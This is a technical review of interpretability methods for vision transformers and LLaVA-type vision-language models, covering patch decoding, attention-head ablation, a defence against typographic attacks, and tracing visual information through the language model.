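A simpler way to interpret an encoder is to apply the classifier to every patch token as if it were the final class token. In a photograph of an elephant, the patches on the elephant should score highest for "elephant". Researchers adopted this method, called patch decoding, from language models, where it is known as the logit lens. But vision transformers are usually trained with the classifier applied only to the class token, so nothing ensures that its scores for patch tokens are meaningful.

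Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested the expectation on dozens of encoders. For each encoder, they calculated the share of images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background's. They call a model aligned if this share is at least two-thirds and inverted if it is below one-third.

| Model | Images in which the object scores higher |
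|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 98.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B (longer training) | 2.8% |

Every CLIP-type model in the comparison was inverted, meaning its background patches matched the object's name better than the object's own patches did. Most label-trained classifiers were aligned, but the small DeiT was almost completely inverted and still classified images accurately. Registers raised the aligned share from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 but lowered it in the ViT-L. The DINOv2 classifier receives the average of the patch tokens alongside the class token, which probably favours alignment, so these results may not carry over to a classifier that uses the class token alone.

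Earlier researchers had noticed the inversion in CLIP and treated it as a defect, which they corrected by altering the last attention layer. Schaffer and colleagues argue that it is not a defect. They trained small transformers to recognise a patch of signal hidden in random noise. The relative strength of signal and noise affected how likely a model was to become aligned or inverted, but the same data could produce either, depending on the random starting weights.

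They also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve a simple classification task perfectly in aligned, inverted and unreadable versions that give identical answers. An invented example shows how. An image has three patches, whose evidence for a class is 8 (the object), 1 and 1. Each patch token stores its evidence divided by a number α, and the attention layer multiplies by α when it sums the patches, so the total is 10 for any α. The layer then adds this total to the existing value of every token, including the patch tokens.

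| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| −1 | 10 | −8 + 10 = 2 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.08 + 10 = 10.08 | 0.01 + 10 = 10.01 |

The classifier uses only the class token, so nothing in training favours one row over another. Patch decoding, however, highlights the object in the first row and the background in the second, and shows almost no difference in the third.

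The proof covers a toy model with a single attention layer and doesn't predict which version a real encoder will learn. It also applies only to decoding without further training, so a probe trained on the patch tokens could learn to reverse the sign and find the object in the second row.

The objection doesn't apply in the same way to heatmaps built from contributions to the class token. A contribution includes the multiplication that the attention layer performs, so in the example the object patch contributes α · 8/α = 8 and each background patch contributes 1, whatever α is. This may explain why Gandelsman and colleagues got useful object masks from an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, even though patch decoding is inverted in such models. For DINO, too, it is safer to measure what a patch adds to the class token than to read the patch token as if it were a class token.

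## What a language model receives from the encoder

Many vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder, but the language model doesn't necessarily receive CLIP's image vector. LLaVA, an open model whose design many later ones follow, drops the class token and passes on the patch tokens. An edit that corrects CLIP's errors on waterbirds can therefore leave LLaVA's answers unchanged.

### The connection in LLaVA

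In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first LLaVA by joining CLIP's ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, an open language model. Their projector was a single matrix that turns each patch token into a vector the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. They first trained only this matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained it together with Vicuna on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. CLIP's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the heads in LLaVA's encoder are the same as in the original CLIP.

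LLaVA-1.5 followed later that year. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and switched to the version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. An image now goes through these steps:

1. CLIP cuts the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches and adds the class token, which makes 577 tokens.
2. The tokens pass through layers 0 to 22. LLaVA takes the output of layer 22, the second-to-last layer.
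3. LLaVA drops the class token.
4. The projector converts each of the 576 patch tokens, with 1,024 numbers each, into a visual token with 4,096 numbers.
5. The language model receives the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the user's question.

The *LLaVa* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library lists the second-to-last layer and 576 tokens as the defaults. The default setting in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, passes on one token fewer than the encoder produces. *OnceSelect* (2026) gives the projector's sizes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

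| | CLIP as a classifier | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Class token | 576 patch tokens |
| Taken after | Layer 23, the last | Layer 22 |
| Conversion | One matrix | Two-layer network |
| Result | One vector of 768 numbers | 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers |
| Next step | Comparison with text vectors | Processing by a language model |

Liu and colleagues tried patch tokens from each of CLIP's last two layers in the first LLaVA. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 90.92% with tokens from before the last layer and 89.96% with tokens from after it. They suspect that the last layer captures mainly properties of the whole image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. Another possible explanation is that CLIP's training didn't depend on the patch tokens from the last layer, because CLIP keeps only the class token after that layer.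 The difference in scores is about 40 of 4,241 questions, which is too small to decide between the two explanations.

The patch tokens matter a great deal for questions about position. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 did significantly worse on What's Up, a test of spatial reasoning, when it was trained from scratch with only the class token as its visual input. One vector holds far less information than 576 patch tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the loss of position from a general loss of detail.

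### Which heads can affect the visual tokens

LLaVA takes its tokens from the encoder before layer 23, so that layer's sixteen heads have no effect on the answer. They make up a quarter of the 64 late heads that Gandelsman and colleagues described with TextSpan, and they include L23.H14, the only head that Locate-Then-Correct selected for removal in a ViT-L/14. In a LLaVA-type model built on that encoder, removing L23.H14 would not change any answer, even if the head were switched off while the network was running.

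The heads in earlier layers do write to the patch tokens. After layer 22, patch token j is

f(j) = z⁰(j) + Σₗ a(j,l) + Σₗ m(j,l), summed over layers 0 to 22,

where a and m are what attention and the MLP add to that token. Head h in layer l contributes

Σᵢ α(j,i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l).

This is the formula for the class token with an added index j for the receiving token. The head's matrix W is the same for every receiving token, but the attention weights α vary. Each head computes 577 × 577 weights, and the decomposition of CLIP's image vector uses only the 577 for which the class token is the receiving token. A head that copies information from the pond to the class token may copy from somewhere else to the patch with the duck's bill.

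The measured direct effects therefore describe what the heads write to the class token, which LLaVA discards. Some of this information can still reach the patch tokens, because heads in later layers can copy it from the class token. What layer 22 writes to the class token can't reach them, because LLaVA drops the token before any later head can copy from it. So LLaVA loses the entire measured contribution of L22.H2, which responds to types of place, and receives only what this head writes to the patch tokens.

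Analyzing the class token can still show that the visual tokens contain information about the background, though it can't show that the language model relies on it. The heads in layer 23 copy from the tokens that enter that layer, which are the same tokens that LLaVA sends to its projector. If a layer-23 head copies information about a lake from the patch on the bird's wing, that information is also in the language model's input.

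### Removing a head while the network runs

Subtracting a head's stored contribution from CLIP's final vector does not change any f(j). Removing a head from LLaVA's encoder requires replacing the head's output at all 576 patches, running the remaining encoder layers on the altered tokens, and having the language model answer again. Each set of heads requires repeating these steps, so trying many combinations takes far more computation than it does for CLIP.

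The result of the edit must also be interpreted differently, because it includes indirect effects and any self-repair in later encoder layers. Mean-ablation also requires choosing between a separate average for each patch position and one average for all positions. Separate averages keep patterns common across photographs, such as sky at the top, while a single average removes them and may push the tokens further from what the later layers normally receive.

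Editing only the class token inside the running network, as Hufe and colleagues' defence against misleading text does, would not be enough for a LLaVA-type model. Such a model takes its visual tokens from the patches, so the edit would change them only to the extent that later heads copy from the class token. The edited heads would still add information about the text to the patches.

### The projector breaks the sum

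The first LLaVA had a linear projector, so one could still split each visual token into contributions of heads by multiplying every term of f(j) by the same matrix. In LLaVA-1.5 this no longer works. *ReVA* (2026), which describes a model with a projector of the same kind, gives the formula

visual token = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · f + b₁) + b₂.

GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the effect of removing a head depends on what the other components contribute. Suppose a background head adds −2 to one of GELU's inputs and a bird head adds 1. The remaining components add 0 in one image and 3 in another.

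| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with the background head | −1 | 2 |
| After GELU | −0.16 | 1.95 |
| Sum without the background head | 1 | 4 |
| After GELU | 0.84 | 4.00 |
| Change caused by the removal | 1.00 | 2.05 |

The head wrote the same thing in both images, but removing it had twice the effect in the second.

One could record the non-linear part for each image and hold it fixed, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for layer normalisation. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1, the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. At x = −1 this factor is 0.16, so the background head in the first image would get a contribution of −2 × 0.16 = −0.32. Removing the head changes the value by 1.00, about three times as much. The fixed factor is accurate for small changes, but removing a whole head often causes a larger one.

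LLaVA improved only slightly when Liu and colleagues added a second layer to its projector. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 46.8% to 47.3%, and the score on MM-Vet, a broader test, from 26.3 to 27.8. A researcher who wants to trace contributions exactly could therefore train a model with a linear projector with little loss in performance.

### Why CLIP's text labels don't apply to patch tokens

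TextSpan uses CLIP's projection matrix to map a head's output into the joint image-text space, then compares it with sentences. CLIP trained this matrix on class tokens from the last layer. LLaVA uses patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, so the matrix may not map them to meaningful positions in the joint space. Schaffer and colleagues found inverted patch scores in CLIP models, which suggests that it often doesn't.

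The visual tokens also do not resemble the language model's own word vectors. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a LLaVA-type model and looked up the words nearest to its visual tokens. Most had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and many were fragments of computer code such as "_status". At the language model's output, the words for the same positions were often relevant to the image patch.

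The training objective helps explain the mismatch at the input. In the first stage of ReVA's training, the loss covers only the words of the caption. It rewards the projector for producing vectors that help the language model predict those words, but doesn't require the vectors to lie near the embeddings of the right words.

A head's TextSpan label is still a reasonable first guess about what it writes to the patches, because the matrix W is the same for every receiving token, but the guess needs testing on the patch tokens. For example, one could train a linear probe to read the type of background from these tokens, then switch off the supposed location heads and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls. This would show whether the heads supply the background information, without the added effects of the projector and the language model.

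### Models with other connections

The layer that supplies the visual tokens determines which attention heads can affect them. According to *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the InternVL family of vision-language models uses the final layer in some versions and the fourth-to-last in others. If the tokens come from the final layer, every head can affect them. ReVA, for instance, uses the final layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and drops the class token. If the tokens come from the fourth-to-last layer of a 24-layer encoder, layers 21 to 23 would have no effect, and these contain three-quarters of the heads that Gandelsman and colleagues described.

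Some models combine features from several encoder layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes a variant of LLaVA-1.5 that takes features from every fourth layer of CLIP. Editing a head changes only the features taken at or after its layer. If features from an earlier layer contain information about the background, removing late heads will leave that information in the language model's input.

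Models for larger images often encode a picture in pieces. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), LLaVA-NeXT, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, uses up to five groups of 576 visual tokens, or 2,880 in total, and CLIP encodes each group independently. Any edit to the encoder must apply every time it runs. The heads may also behave differently on a piece than on the whole picture, since a piece that shows only water contains no bird to attend to.

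*VisionZip* (2025) points out that SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and texts much as CLIP is, has no class token. Its image vector has to come from the patch tokens, so the decomposition must begin there. That brings the analysis closer to what a language model receives, but the language model doesn't use the step that combines the patch tokens into one vector, and that step has its own weights.

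*Don't Ask the LLM* notes that Qwen2.5-VL has no text encoder paired with its image encoder, so TextSpan has no text vectors to choose from. One could translate the heads' outputs into CLIP's space, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did for DINO, but the labels would be open to the same doubts. If developers train an encoder further together with the language model, the roles of its heads may change. Labels from the original encoder would then need checking even if the architecture is the same.

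### Switching off heads that read text

Misleading text in images directly tests whether edits to an encoder improve a language model's answers. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Bohan Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads that respond to written words and switched them off, first in CLIP and then in the encoders of three families of vision-language models.

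Their search needs images with words pasted at known positions, but no class labels. For each head, they draw many random directions u in the space of its outputs. They then compute how strongly each patch contributes to the head's output along u:

attribution of patch j = A · (V − F).

A is the attention from the receiving token to the patch, V is the patch's contribution along u before it is weighted by attention, and F is the head's total output along u. If V is 5 for a patch of text, F is 2, and A is 0.3, the attribution is 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9. A positive value means that more attention to this patch would increase the output along u.

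The head's score is the average positive attribution of the text patches, divided by the sum of that average and the average for all other patches. If the averages are 0.9 for text and 0.1 for the other patches, the score is 0.9. Bohan Liu and colleagues average the score over the random directions and select heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. They search the last fifth of CLIP's layers using 1,280 images, which takes less than a minute per model.

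One intervention on CLIP makes the class token attend only to itself in selected heads, so these heads no longer copy anything from the patches. On RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading words, this raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 54.6% to 68.9% and reduced the share of images it classified by the written word from 39.0% to 21.2%. Accuracy for ViT-H/14 rose from 53.4% to 76.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

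Accuracy depended on how many heads were removed. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the search selected four heads in ViT-H/14 instead of 15, and accuracy on RTA-100 reached only 66.5%. Selecting 24 heads did no better than selecting 15. Information about the text thus seems to pass through about a dozen heads or more, so removing only the few most obvious ones leaves much of it in place.

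On average over five CLIP models, the method beat two earlier defences: Defense-Prefix (2023), which trains an extra token for the text prompt, and Hufe and colleagues' Dyslexify. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three sets of attacked images.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify, as its authors reported | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
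| Bohan Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 |

The averages don't show the differences between models. For ViT-L/14, Dyslexify's own figures are better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 68.9%) and PAINT (76.4% against 68.9%). Neither of the earlier defences can be used with a LLaVA-type model without changes, because Dyslexify edits the class token and Defense-Prefix changes a prompt for CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use.

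Bohan Liu and colleagues' edit for CLIP also acts on the class token, so they needed a different edit for vision-language models. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero for all patch tokens. To select the heads, they measured attribution at the first visual token, in the top left corner, instead of at the class token. They assume that this patch takes over the class token's role, much as artefact tokens seem to do in other encoders. If the assumption is wrong for a model, the search may select the wrong heads.

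They tested the edit on RIO-Bench, where the models had to answer multiple-choice questions about objects and ignore misleading words in the picture. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the easy, medium and hard questions.

| Model | Intact | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95 | 63.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24 | 58.47 |
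| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35 | 46.07 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24 | 49.78 |

These gains range from 0.01 to 1.7 points, compared with 12 to 23 points for CLIP on RTA-100, though the paper's abstract calls them substantial. Accuracy did rise in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and difficulty, but these are not 21 independent results because the models answered the same questions. On clean images, the edit changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. The paper compares the edited models only with the intact ones, so it doesn't show whether switching off random heads would also have helped.

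The gains may have shrunk because the corner patch is a poor guide to the right heads. The encoder may also pass the text on through other heads, as the result with four heads in ViT-H/14 suggests. Much of the error could also arise in the language model, which has learned to treat written words as important and may need only a trace of them. These explanations have different remedies, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Training a probe to read the pasted word from the edited patch tokens would show whether the encoder still supplies it.

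Unlike a bird classifier, a vision-language model also has to read signs, menus and documents. A defence that made the encoder worse at reading would raise accuracy on attacked images but lower it on those tasks, so a fair test includes questions whose answer is the written text.

Gandelsman and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues got their Waterbirds results for location heads by classifying photographs with CLIP's image vector, so the results can't be carried over to a language model's answers. The typographic experiments suggest caution about the size of any gain. A comparable experiment with a language model would switch off the location heads at all patch tokens, ask the model whether each photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and report accuracy for all four groups. It would also report the same accuracies with random heads from the same layers switched off instead.

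### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

The choice of encoder can limit which questions a language model answers correctly, and removing heads would not fix this. If the encoder loses the difference between two photographs, the language model cannot use that difference to answer. Tong and colleagues' MMVP benchmark (2024) consists of questions about pairs of images that CLIP encodes as nearly identical but DINO separates.

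However, the language model receives 576 patch tokens, and these can differ where the class tokens agree, so similar image vectors don't prove that the difference is lost. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* supports this view. Besides the LLaVA experiment, the researchers gave CLIP access to its patch tokens during training, and the version that also encoded their positions had the highest average accuracy on image pairs. Some of the information CLIP appears to miss is probably in its patch tokens but goes unused when CLIP compares one image vector with one sentence.

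An obvious remedy is to give the language model features from both CLIP and DINO. One can place the two sets of tokens side by side in the sequence, which doubles its length if both encoders use the same grid. Or one can join the two vectors for each patch end to end, which keeps the sequence short. In the second case, the projector's first matrix splits into two parts:

W₁ · [f_CLIP; f_DINO] = W_C · f_CLIP + W_D · f_DINO.

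The contributions of both encoders still add up at this point, but the GELU that follows is nonlinear, so the effect of editing a CLIP head would depend on what DINO contributes for the same patch. Removing background information from CLIP alone would also leave DINO's information about the background intact.

Kim and colleagues joined vectors this way, but took them from three depths of CLIP instead of from two encoders. Their 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on several tests that depend heavily on visual detail. They also changed how the language model processes visual tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additional features contributed.

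## Tracing visual features through the layers of the language model

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 (7B) receives 576 visual tokens followed by the words of the question, and processes them in 32 layers of attention and MLPs. It works much like the encoder, except that a token can copy information only from itself and earlier tokens. The question can't change the visual tokens because they come before it. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last position of the prompt, so information about the image can affect that word only if attention heads carry it there.

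Suppose the model answers "waterbird" for a landbird on a pond. An investigator would first read the visual tokens as words, because that takes only one run of the model. They would then replace chosen tokens to find which parts of the image the answer depends on. Finally, they would block attention to find the layers in which the information moves, and use head attribution to find which heads move it.

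### Reading visual tokens with the logit lens

To choose its next word, a language model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix U, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives every entry a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the vector h at any position i and after any layer l:

scores = U · h(i,l).

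The entry with the highest score then serves as a label for the vector.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. The projector's output doesn't decode to meaningful words, but in later layers many visual tokens decode to words for what their patches show. On a patterned sweater, the labels included "swe", "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross". In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to its name in the best layer, typically about three-quarters of the way through the model. Neo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each image, which inflates the figure. But they also counted only the name of the object's class as correct, which lowers it, since "swe" on a person's sweater would be a miss.

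Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in the same model in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. They found that the labels had little to do with the patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26, and they suggest that the model can't yet interpret the visual information in the earlier layers. Mismatched labels are weak evidence for that, because training fits U to vectors from the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next word.

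Other ways of reading the tokens support this doubt. *LatentLens* (2026) finds the text representations nearest to each visual token, and reports that this makes the tokens highly interpretable. On an image of written text, it labelled one token "couch" where the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because "potato" often follows "couch". In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens returned commas, "a" and "in" for visual tokens in layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, it returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

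*Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows that image tokens covering a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward, but points out that these readings depend only on the image. A token that decodes to "lake" does so whether the user asks about a bird in the image or about the weather, so the reading can't show that an answer relied on the lake.

The label may also come from information outside the patch. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found background tokens that decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the objects. When they replaced these tokens at the input, the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model must have computed them from other tokens. A patch that decodes to "water" could get its label in the same way.

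### Newer models and the Logit Lens Loss

The logit lens was developed for text models and later extended to LLaVA-type models, and it may transfer poorly to others. When Neo and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5% of the positions decoded to the object's name. This model is much smaller than LLaVA-1.5, which could explain part of the difference. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that the lens often works badly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. Their heatmaps of the probability of a word such as "cat" at each visual token are sparse and confusing for the original Qwen2.5-VL.

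Their explanation is that information about the image drifts from the visual tokens to the text tokens. Text tokens can copy from visual tokens, but copying doesn't remove anything from the original. Since the image precedes the question, the question can't dilute the visual tokens either. A simpler explanation is that nothing uses a visual token's vector after the last layer, and ordinary training scores only the words of the answer. Training therefore doesn't push that vector to resemble the right word. Schaffer and colleagues base their argument about patch tokens in encoders on the same gap in training.

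Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's remedy supplies the missing training signal. For a word v and a box around the object it names, the Logit Lens Loss is

average over patches inside the box of −log p(v) + average over patches outside it of −log(1 − p(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the logit lens gives the word at that patch. They add half of this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next word. To score the heatmaps, they turned them into masks and measured the overlap with the object described in a phrase. The table gives the overlap in percent on RefCOCO, a standard dataset for this task.

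| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned on next words only | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the Logit Lens Loss | 67.8 | 71.2 |

The original Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than the original LLaVA-1.5 here and on two related datasets, so only the example heatmaps support the objection. The remedy does help both models, and it barely changes their performance on ordinary question answering. On yes/no questions about whether an object is present, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.9% with the added loss.

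An investigator who fine-tunes the model is no longer studying the model that made the mistake. The loss also trains patches outside the box not to decode to the object's name. If a patch of pond contributes to the answer "waterbird", the training may remove the word from the heatmap without removing the pond's influence on the answer.

### Replacing tokens with an average

Replacing visual tokens tests whether the model's answer depends on them. Neo and colleagues averaged the visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet images and replaced chosen tokens with this average before the language model processed them. They then prompted LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of initially correct identifications that became wrong.

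| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Chosen by gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients estimates how strongly each token affects the score of the answer "Yes". Replacing the tokens it selected did less damage than replacing those of the object and its surroundings, even when it selected more tokens. The tokens adjacent to the object matter a great deal, which fits with patches exchanging information inside the encoder.

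The LLaVA-1.5 figures in the first two columns of results probably come from only 39 of the dataset's 4,318 images, since all of them except those in the random row are multiples of 1/39. If so, the advantage over the gradient method would be 28 images to 19 for descriptions and 20 to 14 for yes/no questions. The roughly one hundred open questions give stronger evidence. So does a second model, LLaVA-Phi, where replacing the object and adjacent tokens changed 86.5% of the yes/no answers, compared with 26.6% for the gradient method.

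High-norm tokens are artefacts that seem to store information about the whole image in large encoders. If the language model depended on them to recognise objects, replacing them should reduce its accuracy disproportionately. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) tested this on 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs. The models were asked to list the objects in an image and, separately, to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. The table gives accuracy in percent. The gradient-chosen and random sets are about as large as the set of object tokens, and the high-norm sets are smaller.

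| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | InternVL-3.5-8B, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Chosen by gradients | 44.0 | 15.8 | 71.0 | 16.2 |
| Random | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| High-norm | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |

Replacing the high-norm tokens made almost no difference. They make up only about 1% of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because replacing the same number of tokens chosen by gradient lowered naming accuracy by five points. The result applies to naming and locating objects. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2's register tokens respond to lighting and style, and neither task would reveal a dependence on those.

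Schaumlöffel and colleagues also put all the visual tokens in random order. LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1% to 62.4%, while its box accuracy fell to 1.9%. The model can apparently name objects from an unordered collection of patches, so the encoder must have done most of the recognition. When they shuffled only the tokens within an object, the boxes stayed as accurate as without shuffling. They conclude that the object's tokens mark its extent and that their arrangement within it matters little. This holds for LLaVA-1.5, but in InternVL-3.5 the same shuffle cut box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%.

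These experiments reveal little about misleading backgrounds because of how the images were chosen. Both teams kept an image only if the model recognised the object in the original but not after they covered or erased it. That excludes every photograph in which the background alone is enough for the model to answer correctly. Studying the waterbird problem would require those photographs, and would mean replacing the tokens of the pond instead of those of the bird.

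The language model still processes the average vector that replaces a token, so an answer may change simply because a block of identical tokens is unlike any normal image. Replacing randomly chosen tokens is a useful control, though scattered replacements may disrupt the model less than a solid block of the same size.

### Blocking attention between groups of tokens

Replacing a token removes its information from every layer. To find out where the model uses that information, researchers can leave the token in place and stop other tokens from attending to it in certain layers. They set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. The remaining weights grow to keep their sum at one, so the receiving token copies more from the tokens it can still attend to.

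Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the object's tokens and those next to them while LLaVA-1.5 answered their open questions. Blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 82% of its normal level, the largest drop for any group of layers. Blocking attention from the last position to all the other visual tokens had the most effect in the first ten layers, where it lowered performance to 88%. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in the general context first and the object later. They used about a hundred questions, so these drops correspond to only about 18 and 12 answers.

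They also tested a 2024 suggestion by Basu and colleagues that the language model summarises the image in the last visual tokens. When they stopped the bottom row of patches from copying information from the rest of the image, no answers changed, so LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need such a summary to identify objects.

When the last position couldn't copy from the object in any layer, performance was still 67% of normal. The information must have reached it through other prompt tokens or through visual tokens that had copied from the object. Blocking one connection therefore gives a lower bound on how much the model depends on the source.

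Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of these routes by preventing every token after the image from attending to the object. In LLaVA-1.5, the critical layers were now early to middle, earlier than in the 2024 experiment. This makes sense if other prompt tokens collect information about the object before the last position does. In InternVL-3.5, the critical layers were middle to late, so their location has to be measured for each model.

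### Attributing the answer to heads

The last step is to find the heads that carry the information. Jinyeong Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For one head at a time, they replaced the information available from the image with an average and left the information from the text unchanged. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 1,024 heads, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score.

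An invented example with two heads shows why such a test can miss important heads.

| Heads switched on | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| Only A | 9.8 |
| Only B | 9.8 |
| Neither | 2 |

Switching off A costs 0.2 points, and so does switching off B, although the answer depends entirely on having one of them. Head attribution avoids this by switching off many random combinations of heads and fitting a linear model to the results:

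predicted score = b + Σ θₖ xₖ,

where xₖ is 1 if head k is on and 0 if it is off, and the score runs from 0 (all heads off) to 1 (all on). In the example, A adds 0.975 when B is off and 0.025 when B is on. The average is 0.5, so each head gets a coefficient θ of 0.5.

The linear model explained more than 77% of the variance in all ten models, but it can't represent that A and B are interchangeable. Someone who saw two coefficients of 0.5 might expect removing one head to halve the score. Jinyeong Kim and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. The first starts with all heads off and counts how many of the top-ranked heads must be switched on to restore 80% of the score. The second starts with all heads on and counts how many of the top-ranked heads must be switched off before the score falls below 20%. In the example, the first test needs one head and the second needs both. In the real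 models, the second number was also much larger than the first, and the difference grew with model size, which suggests that the models have many redundant heads.

The important heads were generally in the middle and later layers. The model used similar heads for objects with similar meanings, whatever their size or position, and changing the wording of the question made little difference. How strongly a head attended to the image did not predict its importance. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing.

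Jinyeong Kim and colleagues also examined which positions the heads connect. Nearly all the image information went to the final token and to the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn, while very little went to the words of the question. When the top-ranked heads could send image information only to those two positions, 97.7% of the score remained. Among the image tokens, only some of the object's tokens and a few background tokens mattered. The background tokens could contain information about the object that the encoder had moved there, or real evidence from the surroundings. The coefficients don't distinguish between these possibilities, but changing the background in the photograph would.

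### Few decisive heads or many

Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that only a handful of heads carry nearly the whole effect. They ran each model on a photograph and on a copy from which software had erased the object. They then took one head's output at the prompt tokens from the first run, inserted it into the second, and measured how much of the difference it restored:

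share restored = (P_erased − P_inserted) / (P_erased − P_original).

P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. If P is 5 without the object, 1 with it and 2 after the insertion, the head restores 3/4 of the difference. On 50 images, most heads in LLaVA-1.5 restored almost none of it, and the few that restored much were mainly in layers 11 to 16. In InternVL-3.5, the heads that restored much were mainly in layers 16 to 22.

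The two studies may both be right, because one switched heads off and the other switched them on. In the invented example, removing A from the intact model lowers the score by 2.5% of its range, while restoring A alone recovers 97.5% of the range. Interchangeable heads therefore look unimportant when switched off but decisive when switched on. This probably explains only part of the disagreement, since the studies also used different questions and measures. Schaumlöffel and colleagues checked whether their heads were necessary by switching off the top-ranked ones cumulatively. This reduced box accuracy much more than switching off the same number of low-ranked heads.

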